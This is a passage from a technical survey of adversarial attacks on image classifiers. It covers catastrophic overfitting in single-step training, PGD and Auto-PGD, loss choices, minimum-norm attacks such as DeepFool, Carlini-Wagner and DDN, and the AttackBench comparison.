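Anyone who looked only at the first two columns would think that training had gone very well.

The collapse can happen within 100 batches, a batch being the small group of images used for one update of the weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a copy of a network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer moved images in a useful direction and the network was in effect training on ordinary images. Images with the smallest margins tended to fail first.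 Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so even that attack did not reveal the collapse.

Teymourian and colleagues found that the loss had curved along the line that FGSM follows. They took a model that had collapsed while training at 8/255 and ran FGSM on it at other radii. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The errors at 2/255 are well inside the ball, and the full-sized step jumps over them. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured the same curvature through the agreement between gradients at neighbouring points, which fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the training data. The collapse also happened in a shallow network with one convolutional layer, where setting one weight vector to zero brought the agreement back from 0.08 to 0.71.

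A larger radius makes the collapse more likely, as the second-order term would suggest. Mehouachi and Jabari cite earlier work in which FGSM training on ImageNet left 25.86% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 but 0.08% at 6/255. Single-step training can still succeed with extra precautions. In Pan and Yao's comparison, the best such method took less than half as long as the best PGD training and reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for PGD.

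Researchers still disagree about the cause. Teymourian and colleagues blame the fixed step size: training only requires a lower loss at the one distance where the training examples lie, and it can leave the model vulnerable at shorter distances. Their remedy is to vary the step size. Mehouachi and Jabari blame a mismatch between the gradient and the norm. Just as the collapse begins, the gradient concentrates in a few coordinates, while the $l_\infty$ step still moves all of them equally, so the two directions diverge. Their $l_2$ training did not collapse, and adjusting $p$ to the gradient of each image prevented the collapse in their tests. But the $l_\infty$ norm cannot fully explain the problem, since Croce and Hein report that training with ordinary PGD in $l_1$ failed at a radius of 12, and they suspect catastrophic overfitting there too.

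Two other explanations concern what the network learns. Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. They propose that the network develops a separate pathway that recognises the FGSM perturbation and uses it to predict the correct class. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes had shared.

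Much of this evidence is of changes that occur at the moment of collapse, which makes it hard to tell causes from symptoms. Successful remedies are better evidence, but varying the step, changing the norm and penalising outlying weights (Zhao and colleagues' remedy) all help, so their success does not identify a single cause.

Pan asks instead why training does not repair the damage. He moved the weights gradually from a running average taken earlier in training, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because training is driven by the loss, it barely pushes the weights back toward the average. To fix this, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. One training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset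 and in none of four runs with it, although four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

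## Repeating the step inside the ball

A single gradient step fails when the loss curves between the starting point and the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes a series of short steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual white-box attack. The method is called "descent" because it minimises the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself.

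### The algorithm

PGD needs a loss, a radius, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps. One run goes like this:

1. Choose a random perturbation $\delta$ inside the ball for which $x+\delta$ is a valid image.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at $x+\delta$.
3. Move $\delta$ by $\alpha$ in the direction $s(g)$ that raises the loss fastest for the chosen norm.
4. Project $\delta$ back onto the ball and clip $x+\delta$ to $[0,1]$.
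5. Store the new point if its loss is the highest so far, and return to line 2 until the steps run out.

If $\Pi$ stands for the projection and clipping, each step is

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\, s(g^{(k)})\big).$$

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the attack in this form for any $l_p$ norm. The direction $s(g)$ is the best single step from the previous section, computed for a radius of 1.

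Storing the best point matters because a later step can lower the loss. A careful attacker also checks the predicted label at every step, since the point with the highest loss is not always misclassified.

### Returning to the ball

Projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it, measured by Euclidean distance. For $l_\infty$, this means cutting every $\delta_i$ off at $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. For $l_2$, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$:

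$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

For $l_1$, it means reducing the size of every change by the same amount $\lambda$ and setting changes smaller than $\lambda$ to zero:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max(|\delta_i|-\lambda,\ 0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that brings the total change down to $\varepsilon$. A computer can find $\lambda$ by sorting the changes.

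Clipping to the pixel limits after projection is exact for $l_\infty$. In the other norms the coordinates share a budget, and clipping can leave part of it unused. Take an image of two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, and an $l_1$ radius of 0.5. Suppose a step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.4. Projection subtracts 0.25 from each change, which leaves 0.35 and 0.15. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so clipping reduces the changes to 0.1 and 0.15, and half the budget goes unused. The nearest point that satisfies both limits has changes of 0.1 and 0.4.

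In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never uses more of the $l_1$ budget than the exact projection, and under mild conditions uses strictly less. Parts of the allowed region are then out of the attack's reach. The exact projection of a proposed change $u$ is

$$\delta_i = \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\,\min\big\{\max(|u_i|-\lambda,\ 0),\ r_i\big\},$$

where $r_i$ is the distance that pixel $i$ can still move before it reaches 0 or 1. It takes essentially the same time to compute. The effect is largest for $l_1$ because the customary radius of 12 allows many pixels to reach their limits.

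### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that only two coordinates matter and that the $l_\infty$ ball, after rescaling, is the square $|a|,|b| \le 1$. The attack score is

$$g(a,b) = a + 0.2b - 1.5ab,$$

and the classifier makes an error when $g$ exceeds 1. The gradient is $(1-1.5b,\ 0.2-1.5a)$, so the better direction for each coordinate depends on the value of the other.

Both entries are positive at the centre. One full sign step therefore lands on $(1,1)$, where $g=-0.3$, lower than at the start. Repeating the full step doesn't help, because both signs have flipped at $(1,1)$ and the next step leads straight back to the centre. Steps of 0.25 do much better:

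| Step | Point | Gradient there | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.625, −0.175) | 0.21 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (1, −0.55) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | (1.375, −0.925) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | (1.75, −1.3) | 1.65 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | (2.5, −1.3) | 2.3 |

After one short step, the gradient for $b$ changes sign, and the attack turns towards the right corner. From step 4 on, the projection keeps $a$ at 1 while $b$ continues to fall.

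A run that starts at $(-0.5,\ 0.9)$ goes to $(-0.75,\ 1)$ and then to $(-1,\ 1)$, where $g=0.7$. The gradient there points out of the square in both coordinates, so the run stays in that corner and fails, although an error exists elsewhere in the square. With very small steps, about 27% of all starting points in the square end there. Attackers therefore restart PGD from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error. At that rate, five independent starts would all fail about once in 700 attempts.

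### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Steps that are too small may never reach the edge of the ball. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a test on tabular cybersecurity data, PGD with steps of 0.01 was weaker than a single FGSM step and overtook it only when the steps reached 0.05. The paper describes this as peculiar to standardised tabular data, but on any data, ten steps of 0.01 can move a coordinate by at most 0.1. With the paper's recommended step size, the radius divided by the number of steps, a coordinate that never changes direction only just reaches the edge.

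Common settings allow more total movement. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$, enough to cover five times the radius, and three random starts. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs ten-step PGD with both $\varepsilon/4$ and $\varepsilon/10$ to avoid relying on one step size. It runs each five times and keeps the perturbation that reduces the margin most. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) draw the step size at random and report better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

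Adding steps soon stops helping the attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), going from 100 to 1,000 steps barely lowered the robust accuracy of the defence under test. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that a 100-step attack lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. But when Marius Mosbach attacked the same model with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%. That test covered 1,000 images, so its margin of error is about three points and the exact benefit of the restarts is uncertain.

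A few restarts may be enough to rank models, but not to estimate how robust any one of them is. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates*, the ranking of 20 networks hardly changed between one restart and five, with a rank correlation above 0.97. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three restarts raised the attack's success rate, but the same network design still looked more vulnerable. Restarts also need care if the model's answers are partly random, because such a model will eventually misclassify even an unmodified image after enough attempts.

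### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes between $\varepsilon/100$ and $2\varepsilon$. The loss levelled off after a few steps for all but the smallest step sizes, which gave no better final results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps to explore the ball and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

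Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, which engineers call momentum:

$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(\delta^{(k)} + \eta\, s(g^{(k)})\big),$$

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(\delta^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)}-\delta^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(\delta^{(k)}-\delta^{(k-1)})\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ begins at $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

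- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point so far. In the two-coordinate example, steps of 2 and 1 from the centre would bounce back and forth without progress. If we ignore momentum, steps of 0.5 would then go through $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, $(1,\ 0)$ and $(1,\ -0.5)$ to the corner at $(1,\ -1)$.

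Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. When all the attacks maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, on which steps of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

### The choice of loss

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

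If the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the gradient almost vanishes. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so this would not matter in exact arithmetic, but computers usually store these numbers to only about seven significant digits. Once the margin exceeds about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the term that pushes the true class down disappears. At much larger margins, the other probabilities also become too small to store, and the computed gradient is zero.

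Croce and Hein demonstrate this on Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD hardly reduced the model's accuracy. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though it leaves every prediction unchanged.

One remedy is to maximise the negative of the margin, a loss that Carlini and Wagner popularised. Its gradient does not shrink as confidence rises. However, it still changes with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause numerical trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference between logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

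$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the earlier cat picture, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the DLR loss is $-2/3$. Multiplying the logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at $-2/3$. For the altered picture, with logits of 2.5, 3 and 1, it is $0.5/2 = 0.25$, and a positive value always means an error.

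The table gives average robust accuracy over the 43 models. The PGD column shows the version that performed best most often, which uses momentum and steps of $\varepsilon/4$.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers estimated robust accuracy by four to six points, while adapting the step size lowers it by one or two. Targeting specific wrong classes can lower it even more. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, running Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss against nine wrong classes in turn beat five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models. On one model, estimated robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

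Another approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits before every step. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) look for the scale that minimizes rounding errors relative to the gradient. Multiplying the logits by $c$ multiplies the useful part of the gradient by $c(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ itself depends on $c$. This product is small when $c$ is too small, and also when $c$ is too large, because $p_y$ then approaches 1. With only two classes, the best $c$ makes the rescaled margin about 1.28. For a margin of 40, this raises $1-p_y$ from about $4\times10^{-18}$ to 0.22.

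On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD with ordinary cross-entropy left 79.12% robust accuracy, while the rescaled version left 40.12%. AutoAttack left 39.77%, using at least 4,900 steps. The rescaled attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, but on the other it left 47.05%, compared with 39.76% for AutoAttack. An earlier method that always rescales the margin to 1 did almost as well, so the exact scale seems to matter little.

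Rounding probably does not account for the whole improvement. The margin is small near the decision boundary, so the rule enlarges the logits there instead of shrinking them. Softmax then puts nearly all of the wrong classes' weight on the strongest one, so cross-entropy behaves much like the margin loss.

In the same experiments by Yu and colleagues, the plain margin loss did better than DLR in all 30 comparisons, usually by less than a point. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, the margin loss reduced accuracy to 40.07% and DLR to 45.10%. Croce and Hein had earlier tested 43 models, including many broken defences, and found the margin loss up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better. Neither loss is always better, so trying both is safer.

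### SDM

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, start from the observation that loss and margin can disagree. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss succeeded on 190 images where PGD had failed, although PGD had reached a higher average cross-entropy loss on those images.

Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization or SDM, changes its loss as it goes. A run of 100 steps consists of two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage. The first stage simply lowers $p_y$. While the attack has not yet succeeded, stage $n$ maximises

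$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}} - p_y}{p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{(n)} + 10^{-10}},$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$th-highest probability overall. The numerator is negative, so lowering $p_{(n)}$ raises the ratio by enlarging the denominator. Later stages thus suppress the weaker wrong classes one by one, which leaves more probability for the strongest. Each stage starts where the previous one ended.

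With 500 steps and a bound of 8/255, SDM had an average success rate of 54.3% against four CIFAR-10 defences, compared with 49.3% for PGD and 50.1% for Auto-PGD. The attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which also considers the wrong classes, reached 52.5%, so considering them probably accounts for much of SDM's lead. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, but it used only 15–20% of the compute. On a large ImageNet model, SDM took 3.12 hours on one processor and had a success rate of 70.31%, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours and reached 70.52%.

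Liu and colleagues say that SDM was strongest at every radius, but in their CIFAR-10 results Auto-PGD was slightly ahead at radii of 16/255 and above. They chose the numbers of cycles and stages by experiment, partly on the models they later used for the comparison. The choice made little difference with 20 or more steps, though.

### Fixed-radius attacks in $l_1$

PGD is harder to set up for $l_1$ because the steepest step changes only one coordinate, so a short run would alter only a few pixels. SLIDE, an earlier attack, therefore changes a fixed share of the coordinates at each step, usually the 1% with the largest gradients. Croce and Hein found that the best share differs between models, so their $l_1$ version of Auto-PGD adjusts it during the run. The attack starts by changing 20% of the coordinates at each step, and later sets the number to two thirds of the number of coordinates that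 differ between the original image and the best point so far. When the number it changes stops falling, the attack also shortens its steps.

The attack also spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of three times the radius and the next 30% in one of twice the radius. After each phase, it projects its result onto the next ball and continues. The points of highest loss probably lie on narrow faces and edges of the $l_1$ ball, which are hard to reach directly but lie inside a larger ball. With a radius of 12 and 100 steps, the attack beat every other white-box attack on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 models. It left one of these models with 37.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.8% for SLIDE.

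An $l_1$ bound permits a few very large changes, but attacks on ordinary models seldom need them. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to each coordinate. They tried caps between 2/255 and 64/255, with $l_1$ radii of 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. For each of 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, they picked the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. None of these caps was above 32/255. With them, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the largest single change fell by 80%.

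The attack has to stay within the cap while it searches. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Auto-PGD with a cap of 16/255 succeeded on 92.2%, while trimming the finished perturbations of an uncapped attack to the same limit succeeded on 46.7%. For a minimum-norm attack, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Trimming removes part of the perturbation after the search has ended, so the attack can't compensate by changing the image elsewhere. Clipping after projection causes the same problem, but less severely.

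Some capped attacks did better than uncapped ones. Against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many errors. In a related test on another ImageNet model, running the attack five times instead of once reduced the advantage of a looser cap from 4 points to 2, so more searching closes part of the gap.

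Results varied more across adversarially trained models. Against two networks trained for $l_\infty$ robustness, Auto-PGD kept 95% of its success only without a cap, so concentrated changes remain important against them.

### Frank–Wolfe attacks

The Frank–Wolfe method, a standard technique in optimisation, avoids projection by never leaving the ball. At each step it finds the point $v$ of the ball that is best for the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it:

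$$\delta^{(k+1)} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta^{(k)} + \gamma_k\, v, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}.$$

A ball contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the new perturbation stays within the ball. The formula for $v$ is the same as for the best single step of size $\varepsilon$. Since $\gamma_0 = 1$, the first $l_\infty$ step is FGSM, and later steps correct it. In the two-coordinate example, the method first reaches $(1,1)$, as FGSM does, but its fifth step reaches $(0.73,\ -0.47)$, where $g = 1.15$ and the attack succeeds.

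Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested Frank-Wolfe mainly in $l_1$, where projection is most complicated. After ten steps at a radius of 64/255, Frank-Wolfe lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% by changing fewer than three coordinates per image. PGD lowered it only to 94.19% while changing nearly all 3,072 coordinates, so it was apparently not following the sparse $l_1$ direction. Neither momentum nor steps that move away from earlier bad choices clearly improved Frank-Wolfe's results.

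This test used a radius of about 0.25 instead of the customary 12, so it does not show how Frank–Wolfe compares with a good $l_1$ attack under normal conditions. It is also hard to attribute the reported speed to avoiding projection. Ten Frank–Wolfe steps took 13 milliseconds per image and ten PGD steps took 1,305. But FGSM, which computes one gradient and needs no $l_1$ projection, took 154 milliseconds, while a single Frank–Wolfe step took 1.3. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the programs were written or run.

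## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label

PGD and its relatives test one radius per run. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each test image instead. If $d_i$ is the distance it finds for image $i$, and there are $N$ images, the robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \varepsilon}{N}.$$

If an attack on five test images finds distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, where the model already misclassifies the first image unchanged, robust accuracy is 80% at radius 0, 60% at 0.25, 40% at 0.5 and zero from 0.9 onwards. One run gives all of these figures, so the tester can choose the radius afterwards. Scionis and colleagues point out that each distance is only an upper bound on the true one, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high but never too low.

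Finding the smallest perturbation is harder than searching within a fixed limit on the size of $\delta$. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that projection easily enforces a size limit, but no simple projection forces the model to misclassify. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they handle the misclassification constraint.

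### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the margin as linear near the current point. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size $r$ can lower a linear margin by at most $r\,\|\nabla_x m\|_q$. The margin therefore reaches zero at a distance of

$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_q}.$$

Suppose the margin is 0.14 and its gradient is $(-0.6,\ 0.2,\ -0.3)$. The dual norms of this gradient are 1.1 for $l_\infty$, 0.7 for $l_2$ and 0.6 for $l_1$. Dividing the margin by these norms gives estimated distances to the decision boundary of 0.13, 0.20 and 0.23. The $l_2$ step is $(0.171,\ -0.057,\ 0.086)$.

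With more than two classes, DeepFool makes this estimate for every wrong class and moves toward the closest boundary. In the earlier cat picture, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, cat leads dog by 2 and frog by 3. If the gradients of these two leads have lengths of 4 and 10, the boundary with dog is about 0.5 away and the boundary with frog about 0.3, so the attack moves toward the frog boundary.

Real boundaries curve, so DeepFool moves to the estimated boundary, makes a new estimate there and repeats until the label changes. It then enlarges the perturbation by 2% so that the image clearly crosses the boundary. The process usually took fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's $l_2$ length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. Part of that gap comes from measuring FGSM, an $l_\infty$ attack, by $l_2$ length. When Moosavi-Dezfooli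 and colleagues measured both attacks in $l_\infty$ on smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, which may not be the closest one to the input. Suppose the margin at distance $t$ along the search direction is $1 - t - t^2$. From the slope at $t = 0$, DeepFool estimates that the boundary is at $t = 1$. That point is misclassified, so DeepFool stops there, although the boundary is at $t \approx 0.62$.

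The overestimate can be much worse on adversarially trained models. On the MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues, Rony and colleagues measured a median $l_2$ distance of 5.29 with DeepFool and 1.90 with their own attack. At a radius of 1.5, the network would seem 93.1% accurate under DeepFool but only 69.9% accurate under their attack.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but replaced the loss. For a target class $t$, their $l_2$ attack minimises

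$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big\{\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Big\}.$$

The second term is zero once the target class has the highest logit. From then on, only the first term has any effect, and it pulls the image back towards the original.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions and found that the worst, cross-entropy, gave distances about three times as large as the best. A fixed weight $c$ on the loss works only if the distance and loss terms stay in proportion throughout the search. For one loss based on probabilities, the gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large at the end. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one weight can work throughout.

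To keep pixels valid, the attack searches over a new variable $w$, with

$$x + \delta = \tfrac12\,(\tanh w + 1).$$

Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, any value of $w$ gives a valid image. The substitution mattered less than the loss. On random MNIST targets, the average distance was 3.47 with the substitution and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

The weight $c$ has to suit each image. If it is too small, the attack finds no error, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary but does little to keep the distance small. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest weight that produces an error, running a new optimisation for each weight they try. The smallest such weight came within 5% of the best distance for 70% of images. They also start from several random points near the original, in case one run gets stuck.

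The other norms are harder to minimise. The $l_\infty$ norm penalises only the largest change, so gradient descent tends to shrink one coordinate while another grows. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fall below it. For $l_0$, they run the $l_2$ attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails.

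Carlini and Wagner used their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant such as 100, then trains a second network in the same way on the first one's output probabilities. The second network is used without the division, so its logits are about 100 times larger than usual and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The usual attacks failed for this reason, although adversarial examples still existed.

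Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first broke defensive distillation with an older attack. They scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes and reached the chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images. A month later, their new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. Distillation raised the average $l_2$ distance to a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but the distances were still small. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why scaling the logits down did not make FGSM work.

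### Moving the radius instead of the weight

Searching for the weight is slow. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best weight ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across images, and the full Carlini–Wagner attack needed about 54,000 gradient computations. Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), uses no weight. At each step it moves along the cross-entropy gradient and rescales the perturbation to the current radius. It then multiplies the radius by 0.95 if the model misclassifies the image and by 1.05 otherwise.

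Suppose the nearest error is 0.5 away, the radius starts at 0.6 and the attack finds an error whenever the radius allows one. The radius then falls to 0.570, 0.542, 0.514 and 0.489, where the attack fails. It rises to 0.513, falls to 0.487 and rises to 0.512. Each up-and-down pair lowers the radius by 0.25%, so the attack keeps getting closer to 0.5.

With 100 steps on MNIST, DDN found an average distance of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the full Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, DDN's average distance was smaller, at 0.38 compared with 0.47, and it attacked 1,000 images in less than ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. DDN failed to change the label for 0.4% of those images, but succeeded on all of them when it ran for 300 steps.

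DDN works only in $l_2$. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to $l_0$, $l_1$ and $l_\infty$. Their attack, FMN, projects the perturbation only when it leaves the ball, because constant rescaling hinders the search in sparse norms. It also follows the margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds a first error, it sets the radius with DeepFool's formula:

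$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla_x m(x+\delta)\|_q}.$$

After that, it shrinks and enlarges the radius as DDN does, but by steadily smaller percentages, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up on tuning the attack's settings, starts with an infinite radius so that the first steps are unrestricted.

FMN often came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 steps. With 1,000 queries on two undefended ImageNet networks, it beat PGD in five of six comparisons at fixed radii and tied in the other. But the $l_\infty$ radius in that test was 0.0004, a tenth of one brightness level, so the result is weak evidence about the usual radii. Pintor and colleagues found that FMN had its clearest advantage in $l_0$ and $l_1$. In $l_2$ and $l_\infty$, it only matched its rivals, especially on robust models.

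### Updating the weight during the search

Lagrangian methods keep a weight on the margin but adjust it as they go. In a simple primal-dual method, the attacker takes a step that lowers $\|\delta\| + \lambda\, m(x+\delta)$ and then updates the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\, m(x+\delta)\}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a margin of 0.4 raises the weight to 1.2, so the next step favors causing an error more strongly, while a margin of −0.2 would lower the weight to 0.9 and shift the next step toward reducing the perturbation. Matyasko and Chau introduced a method of this kind, PDPGD, in 2021. It handles the norm in a separate "proximal" step, which for $l_1$ shrinks the changes in the same way as PGD's projection.

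An augmented-Lagrangian method adds a further penalty that grows faster than the violation. The textbook version finds the best perturbation for the current weight before updating it. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that this is too slow to compete with other attacks. Its version, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the weight at every step, and smooths the weight with a moving average. ALMA also works with measures of visual similarity that are not $l_p$ norms.

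The $l_0$ norm is difficult for all these methods because it is a count. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so it gives no hint about which changes to remove. σ-zero, a 2024 attack by a team that included some of FMN's developers, replaces the count with a smooth approximation. A common choice is

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Small changes therefore add little to the count, but they still produce a gradient that pushes them towards zero.

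### AttackBench

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats older ones, but they differ in the models, settings and amounts of computation they use. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, drawn from six software libraries and the original authors' code. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, mostly with each implementation's default settings.

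Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. After that, the test software returned the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack could make no further progress. Fixed-radius attacks ran ten times at different radii within the same total limit of 2,000 passes.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues first take the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. These distances give the best known robustness curve. If $A$ is the area under one attack's curve, $A^*$ the area under the best curve, $\rho_0$ the accuracy on unmodified images and $\varepsilon_0$ the radius at which the best curve reaches zero, the optimality index is

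$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

Suppose the best distances for four correctly classified images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. One attack finds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and fails on the fourth image. The area under the best curve is 0.55 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.65, so the index is $0.35/0.45$, or 78%. A score of 100% means that no attack in the pool did better on any image, but all of them may have missed a smaller perturbation that changes the label.

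The table gives the winners, with the average index over the CIFAR-10 models in brackets.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| $l_1$ | PDPGD (93.2%) | Auto-PGD (90.9%) | Auto-PGD |
| $l_2$ | DDN (92.9%) | Auto-PGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| $l_\infty$ | Targeted Auto-PGD (97.6%) | Auto-PGD (97.5%) | Targeted Auto-PGD |

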